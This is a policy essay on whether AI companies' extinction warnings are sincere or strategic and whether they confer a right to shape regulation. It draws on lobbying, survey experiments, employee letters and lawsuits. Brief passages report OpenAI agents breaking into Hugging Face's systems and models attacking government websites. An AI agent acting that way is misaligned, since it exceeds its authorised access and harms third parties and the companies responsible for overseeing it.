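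The companies mostly avoid making the stronger claim outright. Altman wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI, so that they are "not just made by AI labs". Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that responsibility for the norms of advanced AI should rest with democratically elected governments. Amodei writes that "society must have a say". This phrasing is slightly odd, since in a democracy one would expect the companies, not society, to ask for a say.

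In practice, the companies seek influence over the rules. Anthropic says it proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller companies in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety. Companies routinely lobby like this, and the exemption may well be good policy, but Anthropic doesn't answer to voters for such a choice as an elected legislator does. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he is saying but still thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation.

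### A premise that can make itself true

The companies' argument starts from the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway, which they may be helping to make true. Each can honestly say that AI will arrive whether or not it takes part, but it doesn't follow that AI would arrive if none of them did. Suppose four laboratories would each gladly stop if the other three stopped. Each sees the others continuing, decides that the technology is inevitable, and carries on. Each is right that its rivals will continue, but the technology is inevitable only because all four do.

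Sam Altman helped to found OpenAI because he wanted someone other than Google to develop advanced AI first. Dario Amodei and his colleagues led the work on GPT-3 there, then left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that they had left because they didn't feel the leadership was taking the dangers seriously. The founders' reasons were believable in both cases, but each new company added a competitor to the field.

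The companies have a reasonable reply. The commentary *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats Anthropic's remark that if one laboratory paused alone, "it would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. A pause by every American company would not bind China either. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them.

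That reply is much stronger in 2026 than it was when these companies entered the race. Amodei said in 2025 that until recently only three to five companies could produce frontier models, all of them American, and that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match their engineering. Before that, the competition that made AI seem inevitable came largely from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that helped start the race may be right that dropping out now would achieve little, but it deserves less credit for managing a danger it helped make arrive sooner.

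The pacing proposals make sense only if developers can choose their speed together. Amodei wants a waiver from US antitrust law so that rivals can coordinate, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Amodei still rules out stopping, but he no longer treats the pace of AI as something a careful company has to accept.

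## The case that the claims are strategic

In December 1953, executives from several American cigarette companies met in New York, worried that new scientific findings would lead the government to curb smoking. They decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI companies do almost the opposite. Tobacco companies cast doubt on harm that was already happening, while AI executives warn of much greater harm that hasn't happened yet. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, says these warnings make current problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggest that only the companies can control what they have built.

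Kayser-Bril adds that even the nuclear industry, which can cause real catastrophes, always played down the danger. This contrast helps the AI companies as much as it hurts them, because an industry that behaves unlike any before it may have found a clever new strategy or may not be following one at all. But he also notes that in March 2026, when Meta and YouTube stood accused in court of designing addictive systems, their experts used the tobacco industry's old argument that more evidence was needed. Google owns YouTube, and the head of Google's AI laboratory signed the extinction statement, so the same corporation can evidently ask for more evidence of present harm while warning about future harm.

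### Five accusations

Critics on both the left and the right accuse the companies of using fear. When the extinction statement appeared in May 2023, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" (PopSci, *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*). In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was going (Lee 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

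These critics have at least five different mechanisms in mind, and each predicts something different.

- Warnings may advertise the product, because something that could end civilisation must be powerful. In that case companies should aim them at customers and investors, and should warn most loudly when they have something to sell.
- They may distract from present harms. People who hear about extinction should then care less about bias, fraud or lost jobs.
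- They may raise rivals' costs by bringing in rules that a large company can afford and a small one can't. The company should then want expensive rules for everybody and resist exemptions.
- They may let the company choose its own regulator. It should then favour new bodies that depend on its expertise over courts, states and existing agencies.
- They may postpone rules. The company should then support laws about future systems and oppose laws that affect what it sells now.

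Some of the strategic motives that critics attribute to AI companies conflict. A company that wants to burden its rivals needs strict rules soon, while one that wants to delay regulation needs weak rules later. If critics don't say which motive they mean, nothing the company does can count as evidence against their claim. They can read support for a strict bill as capture, support for a weak bill as delay, and opposition to both as ordinary lobbying.

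### Advertising the product's power

Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) applies the same reasoning to investors: a technology that could destroy everyone must also deserve a huge share of society's resources. The timing of the warnings sometimes fits this account. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, days after it had filed confidentially to go public. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing".

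Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, suggests a financial motive. He writes that the leading AI companies are about to make their staff rich through stock-market listings but are probably not profitable. His argument looks weaker for Anthropic than he implies. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, cites reports that the company's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August and that its adjusted operating income was positive in its latest quarter. Adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, but Anthropic does have products that customers pay for.

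Serazio's own research also counts against the advertising theory, at least for customers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In the ones he describes, AI organises a book club, writes a child's fan letter and deals with a eulogy. If fear sold subscriptions, companies would probably use it in some of their paid advertising.

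Investors may react differently from customers, but some also dislike the warnings. Kahn reports that in August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei for feeding the public's dislike of AI, which had contributed to opposition to data centres. Baker wanted him to present a more positive image. Amodei replied that the public's distrust came mainly from the industry's failure to deliver promised benefits.

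The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen suggested a less calculated motive in a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He quoted John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who had agonised over building the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." A researcher who says his work might end the world is also saying that it is very important. This motive would explain why people with nothing to sell give such warnings, though it would be hard to test.

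### Distracting from present harms

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction theory in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. They reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

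The experiments all used the same design. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. Not every experiment included all three ratings.

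The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
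| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The distraction theory predicts negative numbers in the last three rows, but only one is negative. That result, a drop of 0.42 points in perceived impact, narrowly missed significance after the correction. It did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of just one. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a true drop of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with that experiment's results. Its participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

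So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make ordinary people stop worrying about deepfakes. But survey respondents can rate every risk highly, while parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

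Kayser-Bril's argument is mostly about politicians. He says that official documents on AI risk, such as a 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission document, never mentioned the collapse of society. Then in September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. He adds that within months she was pushing to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The sequence is suggestive, but the events are less closely connected than he implies. European negotiators agreed on the Act that December and kept its rules on hiring, policing and other current uses of AI. The Commission did not propose delaying parts of it until November 2025.

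Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) give a better example of distraction in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. They argue that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, talk of "rogue" AI turned a corporate security failure into an unpredictable quirk of the technology. The warning draws attention away from the question of who is responsible. Both descriptions of the incident can be accurate, since a company can be responsible for what its agents do even if it couldn't predict their behavior. But a company would clearly prefer people to discuss the AI's behavior rather than the company's responsibility for it.

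### Raising rivals' costs

Sacks's charge rests on an old idea in economics. In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle took a job reviewing proposed federal regulations. He expected companies to oppose the expensive ones, but some were afraid he would get rid of them. Yandle explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws shut their legal competitors for a day. Both groups gain, and regulators are happy because the law is easy to administer. Nobody has to lie, and the Baptists may never find out that the bootleggers support the same laws.

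An example shows why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. Suppose one large AI company has 100 million customers and five small ones have a million each. Every customer pays $10 a year and costs $8 to serve, leaving $2 of profit. A new law then requires every company, regardless of size, to carry out safety tests that cost $2.5 million a year. The tests cost the large company 2.5 cents per customer, but they cost each small company $2.50 per customer, which is more than its $2 profit. The small companies close, and 3 million of their customers move to the large one, bringing it another $6 million in annual profit before the cost of the tests.

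| | Large company's yearly profit | Each small company's yearly profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No law | $200 million | $2 million |
| Law covers everyone | $203.5 million | Closes (it would lose $0.5 million) |
| Law exempts small companies | $197.5 million | $2 million |

The simple version of Sacks's charge, that Anthropic supports regulation to crush start-ups, looks wrong as an explanation of California's SB 53. Anthropic helped to propose the bill's exemption for companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Such an exemption reverses a large company's incentive to use regulation against start-ups. Amodei (2025) also pointed out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that tens of thousands of start-ups are Anthropic's customers.

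Anthropic's more serious rivals are not tiny, though. In July 2026 Amodei called for mandatory safety testing before the release of any sufficiently capable model, including open ones, which anyone can download and run. Quartz (2026) reports that he would exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. Because the exemption depends on capability, not revenue, a small company would lose it just as it began to catch up. A developer that gives its models away would also have less income to pay for the tests. Amodei also wanted a crackdown on distillation, which helps cheaper competitors by letting them train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

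There are good safety reasons for these proposals, since a model can be dangerous whoever makes it. But they would also help Anthropic commercially, and they are much better evidence for Sacks's view than SB 53 is.

The cost of computing power, rather than compliance, probably keeps most companies out of frontier AI. Few could afford to train a leading model even without safety tests. Kahn compares the industry with restaurants. Chains find health rules easier to follow than family businesses do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Andreessen instead cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened banking rules after the financial crisis, and says that the biggest banks are now much larger than they were in 2008. Some of that growth came from banks buying failing competitors during the crisis, before the law passed.

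### Choosing the regulator

A company can also gain from regulation without hurting rivals if the regulator depends on it. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that treating AI as an unprecedented threat gives industry insiders authority over matters that voters should decide, including energy use and working conditions. Free-market critics have a similar worry about lawmakers who rely on the industry's expertise, as in the R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence*. Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency fits this account fairly well because few people outside the companies understood the technology.

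But a company that persuades a government that AI is dangerous can't control how the government responds. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, then lifted the controls about two weeks later. In the full title of *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* (2026), Kahn says the restriction meant that the United States had a licensing regime and "just doesn't want to admit it". Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) links the restriction to Anthropic's warnings, which had been far more frequent than OpenAI's.

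Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks corporate plots of this sort would be "incredibly dumb". The export ban partly supports him because it shows that warning people is a risky way to get a friendly regulator, but companies sometimes choose risky strategies and regret them.

### Postponing rules

In the last mechanism, companies use future risks as a reason not to act now. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects ways that talk of existential risk can benefit technology companies. One is that a company can appear to ask for regulation while avoiding rules on "lesser" technologies that could never cause extinction. A licensing threshold set just above every model on the market can have this effect, because companies can support it without changing any of their products.

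People can also call for laws that would come too late by their own forecasts. Amodei used to argue for transparency rules first, so that legislators would have the evidence to write binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that he also expected powerful AI within one or two years. California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, almost three years after the launch of ChatGPT. At that pace, binding rules would arrive after the powerful AI they were meant to control.

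This is a good criticism of the plan, but it doesn't show that Amodei wanted the delay, because someone who feared writing bad rules too early would propose the same plan. His July 2026 call for mandatory testing before release also counts against postponement as a motive, since Anthropic would be among the first companies to face it. Altman's 2023 idea, which applied only above a certain scale of capabilities, fits the mechanism better.

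### Critics who want opposite things

Critics on the left and right often sound alike, but they want opposite remedies. Many on the left think the companies are using fear to escape regulation, while those on the right think they are using it to obtain regulation. DAIR asks for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, complains that the press is obsessed with doomsday while the regulators who should protect the American public no longer function. Luccioni and LaCroix want governments to hold companies accountable and make more use of existing regulation.

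Andreessen wants companies to build AI as aggressively as they can, without a "government-protect cartel" (sic), a phrase The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* quotes from him. Sacks opposes creating any AI agency, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers. He predicts it would lead to long queues for approval and give China an advantage.

The two sides could each be right about different proposals, but not about the same one. They agree that the companies shouldn't write the rules. Someone could accept that and still favour a strict regulator with no ties to the industry, which would not suit Andreessen or Anthropic very well.

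The critics have financial interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in technology start-ups, and Sacks is an investor himself. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the claim that AI safety is a commercial tactic "a convenient line for the accelerationists", people who want AI to develop faster. If a financial interest were enough to dismiss an argument, we would have to dismiss Andreessen's too.

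### Useful claims can be true

Several of the critics accept that a company can benefit from fear of a real danger, as a smoke alarm maker benefits from fear of fire. Serazio says the risks may be real even if talking about them sells AI. Andreessen, who thinks AI will never decide to kill anyone, concedes that Baptists can be right even while bootleggers use them as cover, and says it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives".

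A company's motive affects how much people should learn from its warning. If a company would say that AI is dangerous whether or not that was true, its warning is almost no evidence of danger, and people should look to those who don't profit from the answer. Alexander says that academics with no company ties are just as worried. If he is right, people can take the danger seriously without trusting Altman or Amodei.

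The companies' moral authority depends on their motives. A legislator who believed that Anthropic supports mandatory testing to hold back open models might still vote for the testing, but she would have little reason to let Anthropic decide which models to test.

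## The case that sincere warnings confer no right to lead

Amodei may well mean everything he says about the dangers of AI, and several of his critics think he does, but they deny that sincerity gives him or his company any right to decide how the technology develops. Some of them say that anyone who believes the warnings should stop building. Others say the decision belongs to the public. People often make both arguments together, but only the first depends on what the companies believe.

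### Believing the warnings and building anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied AI risk since the early 2000s. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, a careful builder is hardly better than a careless one, because neither knows how to make superintelligence safe. The companies' case depends on careful people being able to make the danger small.

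The book's online supplement includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twenty times that. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in declared facilities open to inspectors. A new international agency under a council of 15 states would enforce the ban on governments and companies alike, so Anthropic and OpenAI would have no more say than anyone else.

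Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought that Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 km/h, and that the driver should instead stop. After Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, he decided that 85 km/h would have been more accurate.

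His comparison leaves out rivals. Stopping makes a driver safe, but it leaves a company in as much danger as before if somebody else builds the same thing. Lifland takes this into account. He would pause first, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders were determined to race, he would let development resume as slowly as possible without losing to them. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and much of their disagreement comes from this difference.

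### Good intentions under commercial pressure

Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience, which he won't say of Altman or Musk. But he argues that emerging technologies bend "toward money", and that well-meaning people bend with them. His main evidence is Anthropic's stock-market listing. He writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way.

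The listing is weaker evidence than Karpf suggests, because someone who sincerely believed that a careful company had to stay at the frontier would also want the money a listing raises. But the listing does bring in many new owners who will expect a return however sincere Amodei is. It is also unclear whether a speed limit would help Anthropic, since a limit would delay the company's next products but make it harder for rivals to catch up.

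Karpf wants government to supervise AI companies. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already be much more aggressive in holding them liable for harm. He doubts that evaluators invited by a company can replace inspectors required by law.

This argument does not depend on superintelligence being dangerous. If researchers proved it harmless, Yudkowsky and Soares would lose most of their reason to object, but a democratic critic would still want elected governments to decide how companies used it. If voters chose to race ahead despite the risk, the democratic critic would have to accept their decision, while Yudkowsky and Soares would still object.

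A public statement in October 2025 was an attempt to satisfy both groups. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed the statement, said the public needed "a much stronger say" in such decisions, Fortune (2025) reported.

The practical weakness of the democratic argument is that the American public has had no good way to set the pace. Congress has not regulated AI, and Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves. Until someone with a mandate acts, the companies set the pace by default. They probably have no right to do so, but that doesn't settle how fast they should go in the meantime.

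### What insiders have said

Many of the people who build these systems also doubt that a company can choose a safe pace by itself. On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked for government help in building tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

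A copy of the list made that day has 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names. Of all the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By 19 September the total had reached 1,386.

The signatories made a cautious request for the option of a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause". Amodei and Meta's chief scientist also signed, so this was not a revolt against management. Almost half the signatories worked at Anthropic, which had already argued in June that the world lacked the tools to control the pace. The number of names therefore overstates how widely the industry agreed, though hundreds of people at rival companies signed.

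A week later Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed the letter. In his *STATEMENT* (2026) he cited the "serious warnings from the people building them" and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", although the employees had asked only for tools. He believed them about the danger but reached his own conclusion about what to do, which is roughly what legislators should do under the third position.

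Jacob Coxon had signed the statement too, and on 8 September he resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI. He wrote that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon considers the safety work inadequate to the pressure on the companies, though not fake, and thinks private companies should not make this decision alone.

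Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Leaving then was a fairly costly signal of sincerity, because the company was preparing for a listing that could value it at $2 trillion. He kept his OpenAI shares but criticized that company at least as harshly. However, he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety. He feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. His testimony is therefore better evidence about incentives than about misconduct.

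Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He also wrote that he believed the company was "trying its best", but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and were not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

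Coxon and Hubinger agree that the danger is real and that nobody has solved the problem, yet one left and the other stayed. Hubinger's candour is a good reason to believe him, but it is a poor basis for letting his employer decide how much risk everyone else should bear. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to fix it. Passengers might admire his honesty, but they would want someone outside Boeing to decide whether those aircraft should fly.

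### A lawsuit that quotes the executives

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing new frontier models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI joined, relies heavily on the companies' own warnings, and the plaintiffs write that the companies "are not wrong". It quotes Altman's 2015 view that superhuman AI was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic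 AI incident.

California's unfair competition law lets private parties ask a court to stop an unlawful or unfair business practice, but only if they have lost money or property because of it. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to the health or comfort of the community. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they cite both past incidents, such as models attacking government websites, and possible future harm.

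An executive's warning is good evidence that he knew about a danger, but much weaker evidence that the harm will happen. The past incidents are probably stronger evidence for the plaintiffs. And if a court shut down a company largely because its chief executive had been frank, lawyers at other companies would tell their executives to say less, and the public would know less about the risks.

Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a different lawsuit from seven weeks earlier, which accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. The companies are therefore being sued both for refusing to stop and for allegedly agreeing to slow down. A legislature could resolve this by setting the pace the law allows.

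### Would someone worse take over?

The companies reply that if they left, less careful people would lead, including, as Amodei put it in his September essay, "authoritarian powers".

Invented numbers can illustrate what this reply justifies. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if Anthropic leaves and 15% if it stays. Someone who believed those figures could work at Anthropic and warn everyone about the 15% without hypocrisy. Now suppose a law or treaty binding every developer would cut the chance to 3%. Anthropic would still have a reason to stay until the law passed, but no safety reason to oppose it.

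The reply is therefore strongest against a demand that one company quit alone. Even then, it works only if the company is more careful than its rivals and doesn't make them go faster. Each developer can believe that it is more careful than its rivals, but they can't all be right.

The reply is much weaker against a rule that binds everybody, because the less careful builders would have to stop too. The order sought in the nonprofits' lawsuit would stop five American companies at once but not Chinese developers, so the companies could still fairly point to China. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can build superintelligence safely, the reply fails altogether, because it matters little who causes the disaster.

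The companies' argument about who should build AI doesn't answer Karpf's question about who should decide. A passenger who takes the wheel from a drunk driver may save everyone in the car, but that doesn't give him the right to choose where they go.

The companies may also underestimate what leaving could achieve. Anthropic doubts that one laboratory pausing alone would start a wider debate, yet Coxon's resignation post drew more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). A frontier developer that stopped and explained why would presumably get even more attention, though that may not produce a law. Short pauses also seem manageable. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the Hugging Face breach in July had forced OpenAI to pause training. By 28 August, according to Nolan, the company was training a model significantly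 more powerful than any it had released.

### Where the three positions disagree

The view that the companies have earned their standing differs from the two critical views on five questions whose answers should change people's minds.

| Crux | The standing is earned | The claims are strategic | The warnings are sincere but confer no right to lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do executives believe their warnings? | Yes. They say the same in private and when it hurts the company. | Not necessarily. The warnings follow what the company wants to sell or obtain. | Yes, and they keep building anyway. |
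| Do missions bind? | Charters and trusts stop some profitable decisions. | Missions give way when investors object. | Missions bend under pressure, even with sincere people in charge. |
| Do promises survive when they become costly? | Mostly, even if rivals don't follow. | Only while they are cheap. | Often not, and leaders sincerely blame the race. |
| Does support for regulation survive a real bill? | Yes, including bills that constrain the company itself. | Companies weaken bills that would cost them much and support those that hurt rivals. | Sometimes, but companies still try to shape the details in their favour. |
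| Does anyone defer? | Others follow the company's lead because they trust its motives. | Expertise, market power or shared interests explain most of the cooperation. | People may heed the warnings but want someone else to decide. |

If executives were proven to believe their own warnings, that would undermine the view that the warnings are strategic, but it would not show that the executives deserve to lead. A broken promise would count against a company's claim to have earned standing, but it would not show which group of critics is right, since both expect broken promises. That would depend on why the company broke its promise, and companies seldom publish the discussions that would reveal the reason.

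The third position is also partly about what companies deserve, so a survey showing that people trust Anthropic could not refute it. Its democratic version would apply much less to a company that gave an independent public body the power to stop its training runs and obeyed when the body used that power.

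## The 2023 extinction statement and whether executives mean it

People outside the AI companies wrote the extinction statement that the companies' chief executives signed in May 2023. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a committee of Canada's parliament that he had initiated it. According to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), the statement went first to a few prominent researchers. One was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. It then reached several of the big laboratories, where some of the staff signed.

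The 22-word statement called for making "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it proposed no specific measures. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies, and that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private. Krueger says the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. The public list of signatories let them see how many others were worried.

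More than 350 people had signed by the day of release. The list in Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* includes most of the people then running the leading laboratories:

- From OpenAI, Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and chief technology officer Mira Murati.
- From Google DeepMind, Hassabis, co-founder Shane Legg and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim.
- From Anthropic, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president.
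- From Microsoft, chief technology officer Kevin Scott and chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz.

The heads of the largest technology companies, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, did not sign the statement. Some Microsoft and Google employees signed, but no one else in Meta's leadership did. Musk did not sign either, though two of his xAI co-founders did.

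Two months earlier, few people at the leading laboratories had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. Altman had complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, pointed out that the 22-word extinction statement hardly had more nuance but left out the pause. He thought the lack of detail was much of its appeal to Altman and Amodei, because the statement made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. A person can fear extinction and still think a particular pause is useless, as Amodei says he did. But the executives signed only the statement, which required nothing of them, so their signatures are weak evidence of how far they would act on that fear.

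### What politicians did with it

The statement gave politicians something to quote, but the executives already had access to heads of government. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Joe Biden earlier in May, and *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of the same three companies on 24 May, six days before the statement came out.

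Sunak first responded that he was "looking very carefully" at the risk, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. In June, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said the alarm bells about AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it" (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). A few weeks earlier, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Guterres liked the idea and also planned an advisory body on AI. He said it wasn't clear what some of the developers meant when they asked for regulation.

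In September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the G20 that it was "telling that even the makers and inventors of AI" wanted regulation (von der Leyen, 2023, *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*). Three days later, she quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament, then proposed a global panel on AI that would include technology companies and resemble the panel that reports on climate science (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address*).

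In October, Sunak (2023) went further in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoting the statement and saying that when so many of the biggest developers warn of such risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models and said Britain would not "rush to regulate".

These leaders found the warning credible partly because of who gave it. People usually believe an admission more readily than a boast, and a company that calls its own product dangerous seems to be admitting something. This gives the company influence, but it isn't quite moral authority. Sunak let the companies help set the agenda, relying on what they knew and on the assumption that they had no reason to exaggerate. But he kept the decision for the state, saying in the same speech that governments should not let the companies mark "their own homework"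 and that only nation states had the legitimacy to keep people safe.

The agenda suited the companies fairly well, since a testing institute that relied on their voluntary cooperation was less burdensome than a licensing law. The statement probably deserves little of the credit for this, because Sunak had his own reasons for going slowly on regulation, including a stated presumption in favour of innovation.

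### Warnings from before the money

The best evidence that the executives mean it comes from before they had much to sell. In a 2011 interview, a year after he co-founded DeepMind and three years before Google bought it, Shane Legg ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen. He put the chance that badly built AI would wipe out humanity soon after reaching human level at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He also worried that if large companies took the danger seriously, they might secretly panic and start an arms race.

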